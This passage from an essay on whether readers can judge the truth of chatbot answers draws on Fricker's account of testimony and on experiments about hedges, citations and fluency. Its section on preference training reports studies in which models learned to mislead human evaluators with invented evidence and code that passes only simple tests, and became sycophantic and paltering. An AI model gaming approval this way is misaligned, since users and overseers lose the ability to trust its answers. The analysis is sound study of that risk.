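Sources were the only feature Kim and colleagues varied that both increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. People also spent longer on the questions when they had sources, especially if Theta's answer was wrong, perhaps because they tried to resolve a conflict between the answer and the source.

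But 189 of the 308 participants opened none of the links, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5 percent when there were no links. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people with a low "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking less, were more likely to overrely on AI systems.

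Even the people who opened a link accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers. They may not have opened the right page or read far enough, and the experiment gave them no feedback afterwards on their mistakes.

People overstate how much they check. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, the medical experiment with hedges, participants said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

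The links in the Theta experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant to the answer and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they had checked the citations.

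Ding and colleagues call their approach an anti-monitoring framework because they expected people who trust an answer to check it less. That makes the second result ambiguous. Checking may have exposed the useless citations, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The effect of random citations is easier to interpret. A citation in a scholar's article usually means somebody found the work and thought it relevant, and readers seem to give a chatbot's citations some of the same credit before they know whether those citations are relevant.

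The experiment measured trust, which can be misleading, as the Theta results show. Participants rated Theta's wrong answers as better justified when they came with sources (3.90 out of 7, compared with 2.81 for bare wrong answers), yet accepted fewer of them. From the ratings alone, Kim and colleagues might have concluded that sources made people more gullible. Random citations may well increase acceptance of wrong answers, since the links would lead to nothing useful, but a rise in reported trust doesn't establish that.

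### Ease of reading

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to think a statement is true if it is easy to take in. In many of the experiments, participants judge whether trivia statements are true. They say yes somewhat more often to statements that they have seen before, or that are printed in a colour that is easier to read, than to similar statements that are new or harder to read. A common explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is familiar, and familiar statements are more often true than unfamiliar ones.

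The finding suggests how polished AI text could mislead readers. Spelling mistakes and muddled sentences can make readers suspicious of a human writer, perhaps rightly if writers who are careless about grammar are also careless about facts. But a language model's false sentences are usually as grammatical as its true ones. If they are also as easy to read, fluency should make both more believable without helping readers tell them apart.

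Researchers could test the effect of polish directly by showing some people polished versions of a set of AI answers, half of them false, and showing others clumsy versions with the same content. The experiments on hedges, explanations and sources weren't designed to make this comparison. Kim and colleagues made Theta's explanations more alike by limiting each to one paragraph of at most 180 words. Steyvers and colleagues varied length, but a long explanation can be harder to read than a short one.

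Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to examine an explanation rely on superficial features such as its fluency. That would help to explain why Theta's explanations made wrong answers more convincing, but the apparent facts and reasons in them could have had the same effect. The results for hesitant speech do not isolate fluency either, since listeners probably doubted it because the speaker sounded unsure, not because the sentence was harder to process. Ibrahim and colleagues' worry that users mistake polish for reliability is therefore plausible, but these experiments are less direct evidence for it than for the effects of hedges and explanations.

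### Medical advice from doctors and models

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) examined whole answers instead of single features. Participants read medical responses from doctors, highly accurate responses from AI, and low-accuracy responses from AI. When asked whether a doctor or AI had written a response, they were right only about half the time, roughly as often as they would have been by guessing.

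Participants were also no less confident when they were wrong. Their average confidence was between 3.77 and 4.02 for every kind of response, whether or not they had identified the source correctly, and none of the differences between right and wrong judgements was statistically significant. Judges' confidence in the lie-detection experiments was also unrelated to their accuracy.

This matters for Fricker because she lets a hearer use the outward signs of a speaker's role, such as a pharmacist's white coat. Participants saw no such signs on screen and couldn't tell the role from the prose. But recognising the author is different from recognising a mistake. Someone might not know who wrote a response and still see that its advice was dangerous, or might correctly identify a doctor who was wrong. The paper's broader and more worrying conclusion is that people consider AI medical responses as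 valid as doctors' even when the AI responses have low accuracy.

The comparison can't show which feature of the responses people reacted to. Responses from doctors and from a model may differ in length, sentiment and ease of reading all at once, and the researchers analysed these as possible influences on participants' perceptions. The AI responses also date from 2024 or earlier. A current model might give bad advice less often, but readers might find that advice no easier to recognise.

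People may read more carefully when the advice is for them. Kim and colleagues make this point about their own study, whose medical questions had nothing to do with the participants' health. Ruth, whose daughter has a fever, has more reason to check a dose than someone paid five dollars to answer eight questions. But she may also be too tired or frightened to open the link.

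## Whether fluent AI text makes monitoring uninformative or misleading

If Ruth doesn't open the link, she can judge the answer only by its text. People who think this is hopeless may mean any of three things. The first is that the cues are uninformative, because hedges, slips and contradictions are either absent or equally common in true and false answers. The second is that the cues are misleading, because the features that win readers' trust are more common in false answers than in true ones. The third is that false answers contain useful cues but readers miss them.

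These claims need different evidence. To show that a cue is uninformative, researchers can work without readers, but they need a large set of answers that they can mark as true or false, so that they can count how often the cue occurs in each group. Sadi and colleagues counted unprompted hedges this way and found that they were a weak cue. To show that a cue is misleading, researchers also need evidence of how readers respond, because a feature that is common in false answers does no harm if readers distrust it. To show that readers miss a useful cue, researchers must find a feature that readers can see and that separates true answers from false ones, then observe readers accepting the false answers anyway. The evidence on Theta's self-contradictions comes closest to this, since most people accepted the wrong answers that contained them.

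All three claims could be true of the same chatbot, for different features, and they have different implications for Fricker's requirement. A reader who would notice a contradiction if there were one is monitoring, even if the chatbot never contradicts itself, though she gains little from it. A reader who overlooks contradictions isn't monitoring in Fricker's sense, but she might improve with practice. A reader who responds to misleading cues may feel vigilant, but her response isn't the appropriate one Fricker asks for, because it makes her beliefs worse.

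### What a bad filter costs

Take an invented chatbot that gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are true, and four invented readers.

| Reader | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Accepts 75% of true and 75% of false answers | 675 | 75 | 90% |
| Accepts 90% of true and 60% of false answers | 810 | 60 | 93.1% |
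| Accepts 70% of true and 80% of false answers | 630 | 80 | 88.7% |

The reader who accepts three-quarters of the true answers and three-quarters of the false ones is responding to something unrelated to truth, such as length. The answers she accepts are true exactly as often as the chatbot's answers overall, so her filter doesn't make her more reliable, and it leads her to reject 225 true answers.

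The reader in the last row does worse than blind trust. Perhaps she dislikes hedges, and this chatbot hedges mostly when its answer is careful and correct. Her likelihood ratio is 70/80, or 0.875, so her acceptance is slight evidence that an answer is false. The people in the lie-detection experiments had a ratio of about 1.2, so their acceptance was at least slight evidence of truth. The share of true answers among those she accepts is only slightly lower than under blind trust, 88.7 percent instead of 90, but she rejects 270 true answers to avoid 20 false ones.

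How much good monitoring matters depends on the base rate of true answers. If 990 of the 1,000 answers were true, the reader with the useful filter would reach 99.3 percent and the misled reader 98.9 percent. The gap between them would shrink from more than four percentage points to about half a point. On average, then, monitoring well matters less when the chatbot is more accurate. But that average offers little reassurance to someone with a single question about a child's medicine, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

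Suppose that 50 of the original chatbot's 100 errors are glaring and 50 are subtle, and that a reader rejects 80 percent of the glaring ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. She accepts 55 of the 100. The developer then releases a version that makes no glaring errors and only 20 subtle ones, and she accepts 18 of those. If she accepts 90 percent of true answers from both versions, her likelihood ratio falls from 90/55, or about 1.6, to 90/90, or 1. She is as good at spotting subtle errors as before, but she is now equally likely to accept a true answer and a false one.

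She is still better off, with 18 false beliefs instead of 55, but she may overestimate the improvement. She used to catch 45 errors in every 1,000 answers and now catches two, so the chatbot seems to her more than twenty times as reliable, when it actually makes a fifth as many errors.

### Why training on approval might select hidden errors

Real models will improve in this lopsided way if developers mostly remove the errors that people notice. Preference training gives some reason to expect this, because it makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Raters mark down an answer they recognise as false, but they may prefer a false answer if they miss the error. Recognisable errors should therefore become rarer, while errors that raters overlook should survive or spread, even if nobody intends this. If readers overlook the same things as raters, most of the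 errors they meet will be ones they are bad at spotting.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They are mainly interested in agreement with a user's false beliefs, but part of their analysis applies to any trait of an answer. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before preference training, and let r(y) be the predicted rating of that answer. Developers want higher ratings without moving the model too far from where it started. The ideal solution to that problem is

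π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where β is the strength of the training and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trait becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β r) is higher among answers that have it than among answers that lack it.

To see what this implies for errors, suppose raters can't tell convincing false answers from true ones and give both a rating of 1, while clumsy false answers get 0. With β = 1, an invented model would change like this:

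| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 69% |
| False but convincing | 20% | 23% |
| False and clumsy | 20% | 8% |

Training has made the model more accurate, but the share of its errors that are convincing has risen from half to nearly three-quarters. For a reader who accepts whatever the raters would approve, the likelihood ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.4. Stronger training would push the ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so this kind of selection can make monitoring uninformative but can't by itself make it misleading. Monitoring can become misleading only if raters prefer some falsehoods to the truth.

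If a user has revealed a false belief and raters like agreement, a false answer can sometimes earn the higher rating. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that ratings favoured agreement over correction on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, and that these differences in ratings shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also show that a few agreeable answers with extremely high ratings can increase sycophancy under strong training, even if corrections get higher ratings on average.

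Their analysis also limits the argument. If a model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, training has little to amplify. And if a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code, the reward doesn't depend on what people find convincing, though a badly designed test can still miss errors.

### Evaluators misled after preference training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on people. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now outdated. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other using a reward model based on general preferences from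 Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

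| Training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI text can make monitoring misleading.

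Wen and colleagues also found that, before preference training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, the evidence it made up was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent, which removed one of the few cues that had helped readers in the Theta experiment. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

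*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the original study's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them off after 482. GPT-4o classified the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward models received no part of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. Because it couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could raise its ratings only by arguing better.

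Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version trained on general preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and ratings no longer went up at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repair the other two versions or repeat the tests on people, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text. The original paper's first author told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

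That seems right, and the figures in the table shouldn't be taken as typical of commercial chatbots. But the experiment is still informative about a situation that ordinary users do meet, in which a model can't know the answer, the person judging it can't easily check, and the model answers anyway. Asking for an obscure dissertation title fits that description fairly well. The repaired version also doesn't undermine the more modest half of the selection argument, since the model was still wrong on 28 percent of the questions and the critics didn't measure whether people could spot those errors.

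### Assertive answers and later evidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied the raters themselves. They generated 1,500 outputs, mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 of the examples for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive outputs.

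The cautious outputs are more relevant to the claim that cues mislead. By the researchers' count, they contained fewer factual errors than ordinary outputs, apparently because they were shorter and asserted less, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The crowdworkers treated caution as a sign of error, although it went with accuracy in this set of answers. However, the models sounded cautious because they were instructed to, not because they were unsure, so the result doesn't show that caution would mislead readers in ordinary use. The researchers also admit that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased.

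Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and how highly people rated its quality, which suggests that training on ratings could make models more assertive. Llama 2, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Another model, Command 52B, got good ratings while sounding relatively modest, so high ratings don't require an assertive tone.

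A later experiment is broadly consistent with these results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, more than 80 percent of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48 percent. On one benchmark, Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The rise in vague qualifiers complicates the usual view that preference training simply removes hedges. A reader who takes "some experts suggest" as a sign of honest doubt could be misled if training has taught the model to use such phrases because they please people. But satisfaction ratings don't show whether readers could have recognised the misleading passages if asked to look for them.

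### Whether error becomes harder to see as plausibility rises

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, claim that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more plausible and fluent. They ran three rounds of tests over several months, with ten, seven and then six prompts for each of four chatbots. Some prompts were traps that asked about things that don't exist. Three evaluators scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and two analysts compared the scores and comments.

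The evaluators missed some errors that they could have caught by reading carefully. One prompt asked for a trip to Japan in mid-May to see the cherry blossom. The chatbot LeChat suggested three blossom festivals, all outside those dates, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. Evaluators rarely reported this kind of misplaced information. They also tended to give higher scores to answers that were long or had many references, even if the references were poor. In another case, Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit in Brussels and cited respectable sources about related subjects.

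These are useful examples of readers missing available cues, but the study's design can't support the general claim. The researchers never varied plausibility while keeping the errors the same, so they couldn't measure its effect. Between rounds they changed the prompts, the form's questions and the scoring method, and any of these could have changed how many errors evaluators reported. The evaluators and analysts all belonged to the research team and reported being overwhelmed by the work. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter on AI education didn't exist, then listed what UNESCO had done in that field. The analysts counted this as misleading and noted that no evaluator had reported it, but many users would find such an answer helpful.

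A better test would vary the supporting detail for the same true and false statements. If greater plausibility raised acceptance of only the false statements, Oliveira and colleagues would be right about error recognition. If it raised acceptance of both, as Theta's explanations did, plausibility would just make readers more trusting overall.

### The Epistemia thesis

The strongest pessimism doesn't depend on how many errors readers miss. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses "Epistemia" for a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The paper starts from the difference between a search engine, which returns documents for the user to compare, and a chatbot, which returns one finished answer without visible signs of disagreement or doubt. On this account, the chatbot's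 user gets the feeling of knowing without having judged anything.

They think the model hasn't judged anything either. On their view, it produces likely continuations of a text and has no internal process for testing or withdrawing a claim, so a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is only more text. The user therefore can't rely on someone else's evaluation, as she could with an encyclopedia. They argue that this problem persists even if every answer is accurate, and that it gets worse as models become more persuasive, because answers come to feel reliable faster than they become reliable. The reader who caught 45 errors and later only two shows one way this could happen.

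Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate part of this when they say that models can't represent uncertainty and must always produce an answer. Agreement between repeated answers separates right from wrong answers fairly well in some models, and GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions on a hard test. They could reply that this is statistics and not self-knowledge, but someone deciding what to believe needs only a signal that varies with the truth and that she can see. She can evaluate that signal even if the model evaluates nothing, just as she can evaluate a barometer's readings.

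The thesis also concludes from what the model doesn't do that readers stop evaluating, which doesn't follow. Whether they stop is an empirical question. Many seem to evaluate less than they should, though some participants in the experiments on Theta and on medical hedges did check for themselves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want schools and employers to teach people when to check an answer and when to suspend judgement, which would be pointless if the design of chatbots made evaluation impossible.

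Fricker could still object that someone who accepts each fluent answer without assessing it resembles Polyanna. Even if most of her beliefs are true, she can't defend them by saying that the answers sounded right. This may not matter much to a reader who only wants true beliefs about the capitals of countries.

### Experts, feedback and informative hedges

Readers who know the subject are the most obvious exception to the pessimistic view. An expert can compare an answer with what she already believes, however it sounds. Suppose 90 percent of a chatbot's answers about medicines are true, and a pharmacist accepts 95 percent of the true answers and 30 percent of the false ones. About 97 percent of the answers she accepts are then true. Fricker would distinguish this check from judging the source's trustworthiness, but it is an effective way to block false statements.

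Real experts are less reliable than this suggests. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had relevant experience, and nine out of ten made more mistakes after the model's training. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, so they seem to have lacked time or suspicion more than knowledge. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their result can't show how much worse a novice would have done. Expertise also helps least with the questions people most want answered, because they seldom need to ask about what they already know, as a pharmacist knows the dose of a common syrup.

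Feedback could help readers without expertise, if they find out which answers were wrong. In the mock-trial experiment, people stopped favouring a confident witness after learning of her mistake, which suggests that people can adjust to unjustified confidence. If a chatbot's answers contain useful cues, feedback can teach readers to notice them. If the cues are misleading, readers can learn to ignore them, which would bring the misled reader in the table back up from 88.7 to 90 percent. If the cues are uninformative, feedback can teach readers how often the chatbot is wrong but not which answers to doubt.

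Learning this way is slow when errors are rare. If someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day and eventually discovers one in five of its errors, she will learn of a mistake about every five days if it is right 90 percent of the time. If it is right 99 percent of the time, she will learn of one about every fifty days. The mistakes she discovers will tend to be the obvious ones. People can also overreact to a single memorable failure. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using a system altogether, sometimes because they have seen it make errors. Seeing those errors makes them more cautious but no better at telling true answers from false ones.

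Monitoring would be much easier for the reader if hedges were informative. Such hedges helped people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and a grammatical sentence can express doubt. Suppose the invented chatbot hedged 60 percent of its false answers and 10 percent of its true ones, and a reader with no knowledge of the subject set the hedged answers aside. She would accept 810 true answers and 40 false ones, so about 95 percent of her beliefs would be true, nearly as high a share as the pharmacist's. She would lose 90 true answers, but she could recover some by checking the 150 hedged answers instead of rejecting them.

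## What readers can check instead, and whether it meets the requirement

A reader who can't rely on a chatbot's hedges can ask again and see whether the answer changes, open the sources, go by what she knows about the model's weak subjects, or use an uncertainty display if the chatbot has one. Each can catch errors that the tone of an answer doesn't reveal. For Fricker, though, it also matters whether the reader has learned something about the source or only about the statement.

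### Asking again and comparing answers

When a model is guessing, its guesses tend to differ, as they did when a DeepSeek model gave three dates for Kalai's birthday. A reader can compare two or three answers herself. Researchers compare more of them with a measure called semantic entropy, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) credits to Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. A program first groups the answers by meaning. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the method, two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't count. The program then calculates how widely the answers are spread:

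H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c. Suppose ten answers to the question about Kalai's doctorate split into five for 2002, three for 2001 and two for 2007. The entropy is about 1.49. If all ten gave 2002, it would be 0, the lowest possible value. The higher the entropy, the more reason there is to doubt the answer.

Semantic entropy works well on errors that vary between attempts. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four open models with trivia and science questions. When a wrong answer changed at least once in 15 further attempts, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When the wrong answer stayed the same every time, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

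*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind. A model asked three times who composed "The Mission" answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". The composer was Ennio Morricone, and anyone who compared the three answers would have seen that something was wrong. A model asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" every time, but he plays football. Asking again only draws another answer from the same probabilities. If the model gave "baseball" a probability of 95 percent, all three answers would be "baseball" about 86 percent of the time. Correct answers to an easy question would agree in the same way.

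The share of errors that repeat depends on the model and on how strictly researchers define a repeat. Darshan and colleagues counted an error as repeated if at least two of three answers matched. By that standard, three small models repeated 59 to 77 percent of their errors, but a fourth model repeated only 16 to 30 percent. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked for ten identical answers and found them for about 12 percent of a small Llama model's errors.

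Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this pattern holds for newer models, asking again will catch a smaller share of their errors. But the study tested models from 2024 that answered from memory, so the pattern may not hold for chatbots that search the web.

A reader can make the test harder to pass by rewording the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when a question is reworded from errors that persist across wordings. She should also start a new conversation, since the model's input would otherwise include its first answer. Asking a different company's model may be better still. Of the questions on which one Qwen model kept repeating an error, a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent. If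 two models disagree, she should check the answer, since the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

### Opening the cited sources

When a chatbot links to a web page, the reader can find out whether the page exists, whether it is about the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, made the same three checks on reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. These are the results for five of them:

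| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who checks only that a link works and has a suitable title learns little about the claim. She has to find and read the relevant passage.

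The last column doesn't show that most of these claims were false. Another language model judged whether the pages supported them, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. The judging model failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as a citation for every uncited sentence before it, though it may not have applied to all of them.

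*DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40 to 68 percent of the citations from three AI search engines were accurate, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5's deep research mode. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark on which two commercial systems scored 78 and 94 percent. The studies used different questions and methods, so no single figure is typical. In all of them, though, unsupported citations were common enough to make reading the source worthwhile.

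A long list of sources can look like careful research even when the sources don't support the claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on how many searches and other tool calls a model could make from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The citations looked no worse, since more than 92 percent of the links still worked and led to pages on the right subject. The researchers tested only these two models.

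Even a careful reader will miss some errors this way. The page may be wrong, or it may be the wrong page. A chatbot might correctly report the dose from a page about a stronger syrup than the one Ruth has. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) distinguishes between matching a source and citing the right one in its evaluation of a small research agent, whose claims could match its sources even when they were the wrong ones. The links also don't show what the chatbot left out. *DeepTRACE* found that deep research systems gave one-sided answers 55 to 95 percent of the time, and every citation in a one-sided answer may be accurate.

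### Knowing what a model is bad at

Before seeing an answer, a reader may know that the model does badly on that kind of question. In Darshan and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model got 29 percent of questions wrong in a trivia set and 71 percent wrong in a set that required combining several facts. A reader who used these figures as base rates would start with a 71 percent chance that a trivia answer is right and a 29 percent chance that an answer combining facts is right. The kind of question matters far more than the tone in this case, because the absence of a hedge, with the likelihood ratio of 1.2 that Sadi and colleagues' results imply, would raise these chances only to about 75 and 33 percent.

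A citation's subject can matter too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that high-stakes fields are the most vulnerable to faulty references, so Ruth has a reason to check a medical citation more carefully than one about football.

But this knowledge doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones within a category. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions about common medicines correctly, she has the same reason to believe the five wrong answers as the 95 right ones. She may also draw the categories too broadly, since a model that gives the usual dose of a medicine correctly may be wrong about its interactions with other medicines. And her knowledge goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

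### Uncertainty displays

Developers could save readers some of this work by showing how uncertain the model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried three ways of doing so. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers alone. Another also saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. The last group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage.

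None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram didn't, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, so the diagram seems to have replaced the checks that could have exposed an error.

The researchers wanted to test displays like those that developers could build today, so they didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates. Some of the displays may therefore have contained little useful information. The displays also differed in how they measured uncertainty and how they presented it, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference affected people. One possible explanation for the result with shaded words is that readers took the unshaded ones as confirmed.

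A display based on a model's own confidence will miss errors the model is confident about. For LLaDA, one of the models that Darshan and colleagues tested, average confidence on trivia questions was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones, so a bar showing this figure would have looked the same for both. Shading can also raise false alarms, since a word may have a low probability only because the model could have used a synonym. A display based on repeated answers would avoid these false alarms, but it would show no uncertainty about Noto's baseball career.

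### Checking the statement and assessing the source

Suppose Ruth doubts the chatbot's answer about the syrup and reads the label, which lists a dose of five millilitres for a child of her daughter's weight. She now has a good reason to believe that this is the right dose, whatever the chatbot's answer was. But under Fricker's independence condition, knowing the right dose wouldn't be enough to show that the chatbot was trustworthy, even if its answer matched the label.

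Ruth still relies on testimony, but it comes from the manufacturer. Similarly, a reader who opens a cited page and believes what it says is relying on the page's author. The chatbot has helped her find the page, much as a library catalogue might. Fricker's requirement now applies to the author, so the reader has to ask whether the author is trustworthy, and she may know how to do that if the author is a hospital or a well-known newspaper. Checking sources is therefore a good way to avoid false beliefs, but it doesn't show that the reader was entitled to believe the chatbot.

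Repeated checks can provide that kind of evidence by giving the chatbot a track record. If Ruth checked 20 of the chatbot's answers about medicines and all of them were right, she would have some reason to trust the next one, but not a very strong one, because a model that was wrong 14 percent of the time would still pass such a test about one time in 20. Published tests use far more questions, but relying on them means trusting the people who ran them.

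A model's record on different subjects is also evidence of its competence, which bears on its trustworthiness. Fricker mentions a garage mechanic who is reliable about cars but not about driving directions. A customer who knows this can decide which of his statements to believe, and a reader can use a model's record in the same way. Of the things a reader can check, this record fits local reductionism best. But it is background knowledge that the reader has before reading the answer, and Fricker also asks a hearer to watch for signs that something is wrong this time.

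An uncertainty display could provide signs of error, much as a person's hesitation does. But the reader would need evidence that the display varies with whether the text is true. She couldn't get this evidence from the display itself, and her experience of hesitant people wouldn't help.

### Whether changing answers are a sign about the speaker

Unlike looking up the answer, asking the model again doesn't require the reader to learn the right answer. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, at least two must be wrong, which is evidence against its competence on the question even if one of them is right.

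Darshan and colleagues' results suggest that whether answers vary depends partly on the model, not only on how hard the question is. They compared LLaDA with another model, Dream, on 347 questions that both had got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Variation is therefore partly evidence about the model as a speaker, which Fricker requires.

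Some ordinary users also interpret changing answers this way. In the interviews that Kim and colleagues conducted before their experiment on explanations and sources, one participant said they trusted ChatGPT less because it had failed to answer simple questions consistently.

A more serious objection is that asking again is a test, whereas monitoring means noticing signs that are already there. Asking a stranger for the time ten times would reveal little about whether his watch is right. But a barrister may repeat a question in different words to see whether a witness's story changes, and the jury may treat a change as a sign that the witness is unreliable. Fricker expects the hearer to evaluate the speaker throughout their exchange, and her definition of monitoring doesn't rule out asking another question. A reader who would ask again when she had reason to be careful, and would doubt an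 answer that changed, seems to be monitoring in Fricker's sense.

If a model's answers change when a reader repeats a question, they show that the model is unreliable on that question, but identical answers may be right or may repeat the same mistake. Fricker lets a hearer rely on the absence of warning signs only where speakers are usually right. A reader who gets the same answer three times therefore still relies on what she knows about the model's record in that subject.

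### Withholding belief

Sometimes a reader doesn't know the model's record on a subject either, and she gets the same plain answer, with no sources, every time she asks. She has then found no sign she can use to judge whether to rely on the model. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must have a sign of this kind that an inquirer can detect.

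Fricker's position implies that the reader shouldn't believe the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and deny that a language model is the kind of thing that could deserve or fail to deserve trust. On their view, no track record would make it a trustworthy source, although a good record might still justify using it as an instrument.

The best argument for withholding belief is that the reader often loses little by it, since she can still use the answer as a lead. If a chatbot gives her a dissertation title, she can search the university's catalogue and soon find out whether it exists. The search takes a minute and spares her a false belief if the title is made up. When the answer concerns a child's medicine, even a long search is worth the trouble.

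A reader who refuses to believe a chatbot loses more when she can't easily check its answers. If 900 of its 1,000 answers are true, believing none of them avoids 100 false beliefs but misses 900 true ones. Disbelieving everything it says may also be hard, because people seem to take in much of what they read before they consider where it came from. And she may have no better source, or may turn to a worse one.

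### Dropping the requirement to monitor

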